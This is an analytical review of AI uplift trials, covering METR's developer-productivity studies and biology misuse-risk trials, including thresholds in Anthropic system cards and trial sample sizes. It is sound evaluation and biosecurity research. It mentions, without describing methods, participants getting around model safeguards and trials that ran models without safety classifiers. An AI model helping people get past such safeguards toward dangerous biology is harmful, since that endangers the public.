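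If developers abandon tasks because they are hard, unfinished tasks probably hide some of AI's benefit. The direction of the bias is less clear for the developer who finished no AI-disallowed tasks. If that person usually takes longer than forecast, an analysis that does not account for differences between developers would attribute the delays to AI. If they usually finish early, it would make AI look better than it is. METR considers unfinished tasks a less severe problem than refusals and withheld tasks. In the first trial, developers accidentally left seven AI-disallowed and six AI-allowed tasks undone, so the losses were nearly balanced.

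Agents also made time hard to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without AI. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, works on another task for an hour, and then spends 20 minutes checking the result. If she reports the full 90 minutes, AI seems to lengthen the task by 50%, but if she reports only the 30 minutes she spent on it, AI seems to shorten it by 50%. The bias depends on how each developer counts, and its average direction is unknown. Screen recordings supported the self-reported times in the first trial, with slowdowns of 25% and 24% on the same tasks, but a recording doesn't show how to divide an hour between two tasks.

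Some developers said that AI changed the quality of their work or how much testing and documentation they did, which could bias completion times in either direction.

### Whether the estimate is a lower bound

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers, because AI seems to greatly speed up both the developers who refused to take part and the tasks that were withheld. This conclusion accounts for bias but not for chance, which could still have made the measured speedup too large. METR also calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup has grown since early 2025. The omissions seem to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the study is probably missing the most active users of AI.

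The lower-bound argument assumes that people who expect larger gains from AI get them. In the first trial, developers were wrong about the average effect but roughly right about which tasks suited AI better. TFD's March 2026 reanalysis of the follow-up data found a similar pattern. The speedup was 6% overall, 12% on tasks with a forecast saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

That split is weak support, partly because TFD searched for the cut-off. The gap between 12% and 5% is also only about two-thirds of its standard error, assuming equal groups and the precision implied by METR's intervals. A cut-off in minutes also favours long tasks, since a forecast saving of 10% on a ten-hour task meets it but a saving of 90% on a one-hour task does not.

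There is even less evidence that the developers keenest to use AI gain the most from it. People may prefer working with AI because it takes less effort, even if it saves no time. After the first trial, 69% of developers kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed developers down on average. Some said that working with AI felt easier. In the follow-up, one developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

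Very high estimates of AI's benefits may also be wrong. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and examined seven who had said on at least two questions that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. The case for treating the measured benefit as a lower bound therefore depends more on the tasks that developers withheld than on the developers who refused to take part.

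The LessWrong forum essay *cyborg evals* argues that engineers have become much slower at working without AI. If they have, that would also inflate the measured speedup. Suppose a task that once took an engineer eight hours now takes her 20 without AI and eight with it. A trial would record a −60% change in completion time, though she is no faster than she used to be. That figure correctly describes what she would lose without AI today, but it overstates how much AI has improved her work since she started using it.

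### How much the missing tasks could matter

Suppose developers withheld 40% of their tasks, and AI would halve the time those tasks take. If all tasks are equally long without AI, the effect on the complete set is

0.6 × (−6%) + 0.4 × (−50%) = −23.6%

so a measured speedup of 6% would become about 24%. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Effect of AI on withheld tasks | 10% of tasks withheld | 20% withheld | 40% withheld |
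|---|---|---|---|
| −90% | −14% | −23% | −40% |
| −50% | −10% | −15% | −24% |
| −25% | −8% | −10% | −14% |
| +20% | −3% | −1% | +4% |

The last row shows that METR's estimate is not a lower bound if developers are wrong about the tasks they withhold. The length of the withheld tasks also matters. If those in the 24% example took four times as long as the others, AI would cut total working time by 38%.

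TFD uses the trial data to make a rough correction, assuming that half the tasks and half the developers are missing. It gives the missing tasks an extra seven percentage points of speedup, which is the difference between its two groups of tasks. It gives the missing developers a 25% speedup, the largest estimated for anyone in the trial. Together, these assumptions give a speedup of about 20%. TFD deliberately uses values that favour a large speedup and does not present the result as a best guess.

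The true figure could still be higher than 20%. The correction makes a generous allowance for the missing developers, but it assumes that AI helps only a little more with the missing tasks than with the tasks METR observed. Developers may have withheld tasks because they expected AI to save much more time on them than on any task they submitted.

Records of AI use have the opposite gap. METR (2026) estimated time savings from the Claude Code transcripts of seven of its staff, and warns that transcripts leave out tasks people do without AI. Its estimate therefore probably overstates the overall benefit. However, the transcript and trial estimates cannot serve as the two ends of a range, because they cover different people and different work.

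### Which missing tasks should count

Developers might never have started some of the withheld tasks without AI. *Task Substitution and Uplift*, a note by METR (2026), shows why this matters, using the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four pull requests. When AI doubles her speed on pull requests, she writes eight in the same four hours.

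With AI, her old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, or 25% less time. Her new day's work takes eight hours instead of the 12 it would have taken without AI, or 33% less time. The ratios of time without AI to time with it are 1.33 and 1.5. Under METR's assumptions, the value of her work rises by a factor between the two. The range widens as AI's effect on one kind of work grows. If each pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the ratios are 1.67 and 3, and value rises by a factor of 2.24 in METR's example.

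Adding every withheld task to the trial could therefore make the estimate a worse measure of value, because a 20-hour task that AI does in two may not have been worth 20 hours to anyone. METR thinks the task lists in both its trials fall between what developers would do without AI and what they choose to do with it. Its ranking of the three measures also holds only if people know how much AI helps with each task, and the developers in the first trial greatly overestimated this.

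### Bounds for missing results

When researchers know which results are missing, they can calculate how much those results could change the answer. The simplest method, named after the economist Charles Manski, replaces the missing results with the best and worst possible values. Suppose a trial has 100 people in each group. With AI, all 100 finish the test and 60 pass. Without AI, 80 finish and 40 pass. Among those who finished, AI appears to raise the pass rate by 10 percentage points, from 50% to 60%. The true increase is 20 points if all 20 missing people would have failed, and zero if they all would have passed.

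Manski bounds require almost no assumptions but are often too wide to be useful. They also require an outcome with a lowest and a highest possible value, and completion time has no maximum. Becker and colleagues ran a similar check in the first trial, on 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the study. They did not know how long the developers would have spent on changes after review, so they assumed an hour for tasks in one group and zero for tasks in the other, then swapped the two. The slowdown was 14% in one case and 23% in the other, compared with 19% in the main analysis.

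Lee bounds are usually narrower. They apply when one group loses more results than the other, and they assume that developers would finish with AI any task they would finish without it. Suppose developers finish 90 of 100 tasks with AI and 72 of 100 without it. The AI group then includes 18 extra tasks that developers would have abandoned without AI, but nobody knows which ones. The analyst gets one bound by removing the 18 slowest tasks from the AI group and comparing the remaining 72 with the group without AI, and the other bound by removing the 18 fastest instead.

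If the tasks without AI average 75 minutes, and those with AI consist of 18 that took 20 minutes, 54 that took 60 and 18 that took 180, the calculation is:

| AI tasks included | Average time with AI | Change in completion time |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 76 minutes | +1% |
| Without the 18 slowest | 50 minutes | −33% |
| Without the 18 fastest | 90 minutes | +20% |

The true effect on tasks that developers would finish either way lies between −33% and +20%, apart from chance error. If the abandoned tasks were mostly hard ones, the effect is probably nearer −33%. The assumption behind the method can fail, for example if a developer wastes a day on bad AI output and gives up on a task they would have finished by hand.

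Neither Lee bounds nor Manski bounds can account for the tasks that developers withheld from METR. Lee bounds work only for tasks that METR had already assigned, and Manski bounds would require at least a count of the withheld tasks.

### Control participants who use AI anyway

Someone who dislikes working without AI can secretly use it on a task where the study disallows it, instead of refusing, withholding or abandoning the task. Suppose AI cuts the average task from 100 minutes to 70. If developers secretly use it on a random fifth of their AI-disallowed tasks, the average for all AI-disallowed tasks falls to 94 minutes, and the measured change is −26% instead of −30%.

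The bias is larger if people cheat where AI helps most. Suppose AI cuts a fifth of tasks from 100 minutes to 30 and the rest from 100 to 80, which again gives an average of 70. If developers break the rule on the tasks where AI saves 70 minutes, the average with AI disallowed falls from 100 to 86 minutes, and the measured change is only −19%. Dividing the 16-minute difference by the difference in AI use (0.8), as in a complier calculation, gives a saving of 20 minutes. That is correct for the tasks on which developers obeyed the rule, but it excludes the tasks where AI helped most.

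METR found forbidden AI use in three of 54 recordings from the first trial, too few to change the result much. Developers could also use search engines on AI-disallowed tasks, and Becker and colleagues note that these sometimes rely on AI. METR gives no figure for forbidden AI use in the follow-up, where developers had more reason to cheat. Stricter monitoring would reduce cheating but might also lead more people to refuse to take part.

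### What METR has published since

As of early December 2026, METR's research page lists no later trial that compares developers with and without AI. METR's newer results come from other methods, each of which has gaps.

In the survey of technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026, the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast. On METR's three questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and a survey about using AI may attract enthusiasts, whom trials that take AI away tend to lose. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, which METR tentatively attributes to their knowing how badly developers had misjudged AI's effect in the first trial.

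METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal company data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. These figures describe the whole company's progress, which also depends on computing power and staffing, so they don't measure how much faster each researcher works.

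METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports the newest result, from a randomized pilot in which everyone worked on speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 45% reduction. Participants could not keep tasks out of the study, and counting only active human time avoids having to decide how to treat hours when an agent works alone. But everyone had an AI model, so the pilot compares a newer model with an older one and cannot show how long the work would take without AI.

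## Biology trials built to measure misuse risk

Trials of misuse risk, unlike METR's pilot, need a group without AI because they test whether AI lets novices do something dangerous that they could not do with a search engine.

The early trials tested written plans, not whether anyone could carry them out. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, reported on 12 teams of three people who planned a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet and others also had a chatbot, and expert judges' ratings of the plans' viability showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The same month, OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 in 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and it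 is even less certain that GPT-4 helped the biologists more than the students.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published test of hands-on work. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the test between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 sessions of four hours each. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

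Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment, and nobody received technical instruction afterwards. The five tasks used harmless materials and represented parts of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who tested the samples did not know which group had produced them, so their expectations could not affect the results. Four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

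| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | One-sided P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 0.29 |
| Primary outcome: cell culture, cloning and virus production | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |

Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of all three central tasks as the primary outcome. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three. Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes for METR (2026) that the result led several of them to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

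### When almost nobody succeeds

A test has a floor effect when it is so hard that most people fail with or without help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, based on pilot simulations, and the actual rates were far lower. With so few successes, adding up the participants gives a misleading idea of how much the trial can show. If a people succeed out of n₁ in one group and b out of n₂ in the other, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between their success rates is about

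√(1/a + 1/b − 1/n₁ − 1/n₂)

Four people succeeded with AI and five without it, and the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. With so few successes, the standard error of the log of this ratio is 0.65, and the 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by 3.6 to the estimate multiplied by 3.6. Hong and colleagues' more exact method gives an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three-quarters. At the planned rates, about 31 people with AI and 14 without it would have succeeded, and the factor would have been 1.7 instead of 3.6.

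The same result looks much more precise in percentage points. The difference was −1.4 points, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9, which excludes the 15-point gain that forecasters had expected. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is fair for a gain in points on these tasks but harder to apply to a real attempt. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not require participants to combine the separate tasks into one project. In a real attempt, success without AI would probably be much rarer than the trial's 6.6%, so a small gain in points could be a large proportional increase in the number of people who succeed.

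Counting only people who completed all three tasks also discards information. More people with AI than without it completed cell culture (53 versus 42) and virus production (14 versus 9). Slightly fewer completed cloning (12 versus 14), and fewer of those who did also completed virus production.

To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that partly pools their results. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model and its starting assumptions are right, the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range. The model also gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps. But Hong and colleagues added this analysis after the fact, and five tasks provide little information about how much the effect varies between tasks. The upper limit of 2.62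 therefore depends partly on the model's assumptions about that variation.

### A result on both sides of the significance line

Cell culture provides the trial's best evidence that AI helped. The gap was 13.6 percentage points, with an interval from −1.8 to +28.1. The P-value was 0.059 in a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit from AI. The more common two-sided test would roughly double it.

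Hong and colleagues also ran a per-protocol analysis of the 64 people in each group who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished every task early. In this subset, 79.7% of people with AI and 62.5% of people without it succeeded at cell culture, and the one-sided P-value fell to 0.025. A reader who relied only on the 0.05 threshold would conclude that AI helps people who attend regularly.

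This evidence is weaker than it looks, because attendance came after random assignment, so having AI could have affected who attended. The analysis excludes 13 people with AI and 12 without, including two in each group who had succeeded. If failing made people with AI more likely to leave than people without it, the exclusions would exaggerate the benefit of AI. The similar numbers are reassuring, but they do not show that the same kinds of people left.

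The P-values also depend on very few people. One more success in the full AI group would have lowered the P-value from 0.059 to about 0.04, and two fewer successes in the per-protocol AI group would have raised it from 0.025 to about 0.06. On a two-sided test, the per-protocol P-value would be almost exactly 0.05. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks because they reasoned that each involves a distinct skill. That is reasonable for a reader who was interested in cell culture from the start, but a reader who picks it out because it had the best result should correct for the four secondary tasks, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125.

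People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, with an interval from one to eleven days, and needed fewer attempts. The average counts people who never succeeded as having taken the full length of the study, so it partly repeats the evidence from success rates. AI probably helped with this task, but the per-protocol figure adds little evidence that it did.

### What the subgroup and token tests could detect

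Too few people completed the later tasks for a useful subgroup analysis, so Hong and colleagues looked for moderators only in the cell culture task. AI multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 overall. The table shows how that multiplier changes for a participant who is one standard deviation higher on a given characteristic.

| Characteristic | Change in AI's odds ratio | 95% interval | P-value |
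|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | × 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 |
| Biology experience | × 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 |
| AI experience | × 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 |

None of these interactions is statistically significant, but the estimates are not all small. Taken at face value, the estimate in the last row implies that AI made no difference to people whose AI experience was one standard deviation above average and roughly tripled the odds for people one standard deviation below. Its interval is also compatible with a modest difference in the other direction.

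The trial had an 80% chance of detecting this interaction only if the odds ratio changed by a factor of about 2.8 for each standard deviation of AI experience, a nearly eightfold difference in the odds ratio between someone one standard deviation below average and someone one above. For nonverbal reasoning, the factor is about 3.5. The trial would usually have missed smaller differences, which could still matter a great deal to a risk assessor.

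The trial also could not compare novices with experts, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants averaged about 5 points out of 30 on the biology survey, and a test within such a narrow range of knowledge cannot show how AI would affect a trained biologist. Researchers gave the reasoning test at the end of the study, when only 127 people took it, so its result describes those who stayed.

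Reasoning predicted success in both groups. Each additional standard deviation in reasoning multiplied the odds of success by 1.95 without AI (P = 0.020) and by 1.84 with it (P = 0.075). The two odds ratios are almost the same, although only the first is statistically significant.

To test for a dose-response relationship, Hong and colleagues compared people within the AI group by the average number of tokens they used per session. Each additional standard deviation multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73 (P = 0.34). This result is too imprecise to support their conclusion that it "argues against a simple dose-response relationship". It is compatible with anything from a 29% fall in the odds to a 173% increase, and the central estimate points towards a benefit from heavier use.

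Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret, because participants chose how much to use AI, from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens in total. The token count also covers whole sessions, in which people could work on several tasks. Someone who finished cell culture early and then spent weeks asking about cloning would count as a heavy user, although most of those tokens had nothing to do with the outcome. The number of images people uploaded did not predict success either (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52), but that comparison has the same problems.

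### Counting partial progress

Researchers can reduce floor effects by recording how far people get through a task. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into steps and monitored 22 of them. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on every step except the last step of cloning. In a statistical model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96% for each task.

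The count of 21 is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are not independent. Everyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has passed the first three, so a group that starts ahead will tend to stay ahead. The same people also worked on all four tasks, so a few more persistent participants in the AI group could have put it ahead on many steps.

Measuring intermediate steps makes an effect easier to detect, but it can exaggerate how much the effect matters. Suppose that, of 100 people without AI, 30 get halfway through a project and 3 finish. Of 100 people with AI, 50 get halfway. If one in ten of the extra 20 finish, as in the group without AI, the number of finishers rises from 3 to 5. If AI got those 20 halfway but they lack the skills for the rest, the number stays at 3. A trial of this size would probably detect the gain at halfway, but it could not distinguish 3 finishers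 from 5.

An intermediate step in a task may not measure progress toward the final one. In the virus-production task, 14 people in the AI group met the criterion for final success, but only 10 met the criterion for a milestone that was supposed to come earlier. The two criteria used different measurements, and Hong and colleagues had lowered the one for final success after the study ended, but before they knew which group anyone was in. The AI group led by 14 to 9 on final success, but the two groups were level on the earlier milestone, with 10 people each.

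The cloning task had an even larger problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and a co-author from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and RAND re-examined the AI group's notebooks and conversations. The original coding counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, so most of the failures seemed to come from a lack of manual skill.

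But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, and only some of those were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt and found that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination. Another four had the right materials but the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate in the hands-on part was as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

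People could work out which materials to choose on a computer, and the transcripts show that models often gave wrong advice about this. The trial's low success rate is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that the need for manual skill protects against misuse. The 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with the right materials, because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been the most capable. These counts come from the AI group, so they show where people with AI failed, but not whether AI made that failure more or less likely.

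### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work done entirely on a computer ("in silico"). "Dual-use" means useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Participants used either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models to work on eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

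Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming and long-form tasks, usually one each, either with AI or without it. AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold.

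The gains were large on most tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it. Novices with AI also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison partly reflects a difference in time.

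The study collected many answers, but six of the eight sets depend on the same ten participants. Some participants already had experience testing language models, so people without it may benefit less from AI. Alternating conditions in a fixed pattern is also less reliable than assigning them at random, although comparing participants with themselves removes the effect of lasting differences in ability.

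Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On a molecular-biology test, models scored 49.2%, experts 32.5%, and novices with AI 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, models scored 60.5% and novices with AI 42.2%. The novices seem to have overruled correct answers, asked the questions badly, or used weaker models.

The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on less structured problems. But the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early because some participants had found its questions online, which may also explain the novices' advantage.

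### Why the two results differ

Both trials used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so model generation is unlikely to explain the difference in their results. Refusals cannot explain the weaker laboratory result either, because Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers. Zhang and colleagues' participants used models with safeguards, but 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of trouble getting around them.

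The gap narrows when both results use the same measure. At a baseline accuracy of 5%, Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio corresponds to a 2.4- to 5.3-fold increase. Active Site's pooled estimate for a typical task is 1.42-fold, with an upper limit of 2.62. The intervals overlap slightly, but a real difference still seems likely.

Few people succeeded in Active Site's laboratory trial, which made its result less certain but didn't necessarily shrink the ratio between success rates with and without AI. Suppose AI raises the share of people with a workable plan from 20% to 60%, and one in ten of those people has the manual skill to carry it out. Success then rises from 2% to 6%. AI has tripled the success rate, but a trial of Active Site's size would usually miss the difference. If the effect in the laboratory really was smaller, the cause must be something about the work or how people used the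 models.

The type of task is a plausible cause. A benchmark question only requires a written answer, whereas someone growing cells must also carry out the instructions and notice what is going wrong. Participants in both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. But hands-on difficulty does not explain the errors in choosing materials for cloning.

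Novices also did no better with AI on one of the computer tasks, a long-form virology problem, scoring 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. Everyone had received the paper the problem was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage in finding information. That is plausible, but they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer.

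Users' skill at drawing out what a model can do, known as elicitation, probably limited both results. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group also became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Righetti argues that trials like this one measure a model's ability together with the participants' ability to use it, and may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools.

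Task type and elicitation are hard to separate here. A benchmark question usually gives a model the information it needs in the right technical terms, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to tell the model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do, so the novices' lack of knowledge could have made them worse at both asking for advice and recognizing when it was wrong.

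### Results with 2026 models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back in the cloning task, and they expect that a new trial might find greater uplift. However, their evidence is about the quality of the advice, and better advice would help most where bad advice was the obstacle. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. The number would probably have been lower than 25, because the people who chose wrongly may also have been less skilled at lab work. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work.

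Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its public report on the model's testing, includes a newer trial in which 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. The plans earned an average of 64% of the available points with AI and 37% with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, biologists gained less than one point out of ten with GPT-4. The two trials used different tasks and scoring, so the larger gain in the newer trial is not a measure of progress, but it is in the expected direction.

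Judges did not consider any of the plans in Anthropic's trial fully viable. Similarly, in the laboratory, AI seemed to help people make partial progress but did not measurably increase the number who finished. A plan that earns 64% of the points may need only a small correction or contain an error that makes it useless, and the average score does not show which.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks used to test models alone are now too easy to distinguish between models, the opposite problem from Active Site's hardest tasks. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. A high score on these tasks could justify another laboratory trial, but the size of the uplift can't safely be inferred from it, given the gap between Active Site's result and the benchmarks.

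The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their answers show that they expect a gain in the laboratory to produce a much smaller gain in the ability to cause harm. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw Active Site's results and each other's forecasts. The estimates could still be wrong, and forecasters had greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the original trial.

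## Study designs that would support risk assessment

An AI developer has to decide which safeguards a new model needs before releasing it. A trial can inform that decision only if the developer knows which results would change it. In July 2025, few developers had evidence from trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, lists a trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had run one on GPT-4 in 2024.

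### Thresholds in system cards

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic measured uplift as the average score with AI divided by the average score without it. It considered risk acceptable if uplift was 2.8× or less, and significantly higher if uplift was 5× or more or "raw uplift" was at least 0.8.

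| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53× |

Opus 4 stayed below 2.8×, and every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic still thought the result was too close to rule out a dangerous capability, and released the model with stronger safeguards. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of this step as "precautionary and provisional".

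The trial's small size supports that caution. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from about 1.8× to 3.6×, and its upper end is well past the acceptable limit. The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's average, which comes from only a few people. If that average had been 22%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have given an uplift of 2.9×.

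No model could have reached the upper threshold of 5×, because the control group averaged 25% and nobody can score more than 100%, which limits the ratio to 4×. A model could have reached the alternative threshold of 0.8 only if "raw uplift" means the score with AI, because the gain over the control group could not exceed 0.75.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the threshold. On its Frontier Red Team site, Anthropic argues for comparing AI with the most easily accessible alternative, the internet. But its system cards define uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, and ordinary search engines now include AI answers. Suppose people succeed at a task 2% of the time with 2023 tools, 6% with models anyone can already download, and 8% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 4× relative to 2023 tools but 1.3× relative to the downloadable models. Planners preparing defences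 against AI misuse in general need the 4× figure, and a developer deciding whether to withhold the new model needs the 1.3× figure.

Anthropic used other criteria in its later trials. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a laboratory protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 kinds of error that would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 errors notable. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, and the best protocol had two.

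In a separate trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. The criterion was whether any of them produced a plan that graders considered both credible and substantially improved by the model, and none did.

By September 2026, Anthropic was treating its most capable models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and applied safeguards on that basis. Another trial with novices would change that decision only if it showed that the safeguards were unnecessary. It is harder to judge whether a model can replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. In June, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 could not, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

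### Why an average is not enough

A risk assessor could estimate how many attacks would succeed by multiplying the number of people who try by their average success rate, but a few people may account for most of the successes. Suppose 1,000 people try. Of these, 950 are casual users with a 0.1% chance of success each, and 50 are well trained and persistent, with a 10% chance each. About six attempts would succeed, five of them by people in the smaller group. A trial with 100 people drawn at random would include about five from the smaller group and would probably produce no successes.

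The assessor therefore needs an upper bound on what capable users could achieve as well as an average. Part of the calculation is statistical. If none of n people succeed, the 95% upper limit on their success rate, p, solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For the ten biologists in Anthropic's scenario trial, the upper limit p on the success rate is 26%, so the result is compatible with one in four similar people succeeding. Lowering that limit to 1% would require a trial of about 300 people in which no one succeeded.

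This limit applies only to people who use AI as well as the participants did. McCaslin and colleagues, whose STREAM standard includes an appendix on human studies, interviewed people who had run such trials. Many said that participants used AI less than researchers expected, for example because they didn't know they could upload photographs of their experiments. Some said that participants relied too heavily on AI and neglected the internet. Most thought that studies of a model's maximum capability should train participants or recruit people who already know the tools.

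Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise that paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of plant-disease specialists from that of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. But the exercise did not measure uplift, because every team had the model. It also had only two specialist teams and three generalist ones, too few to show that expertise made little difference. Anthropic also found that even experienced users have difficulty getting the most scientific help out of a model, so the best-trained group in a trial may still not get all the help the model can give.

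Real attackers can also keep trying. If AI raises the chance of success on each attempt from 5% to 10%, and attempts are independent, it raises the chance of at least one success in ten attempts from 40% to 65%. The ratio of the chance with AI to the chance without it falls from 2 to 1.6, but the gain rises from 5 percentage points to 25. In practice, attempts are not independent, because someone who lacks a necessary skill may fail every time. A trial that allows several attempts can measure how much persistence helps.

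### How many people a trial needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from p₀ to p₁ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
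|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | About 80 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |

AI doubles the success rate in every row, but the trial needs more people when success is rarer. Active Site's laboratory trial had fewer than 80 people in each group. Paying participants $25 an hour in a trial with 430 people in each group and the same 156 hours of sessions per person would cost about $3.4 million. That would cover one overall comparison, and subgroup comparisons would require more.

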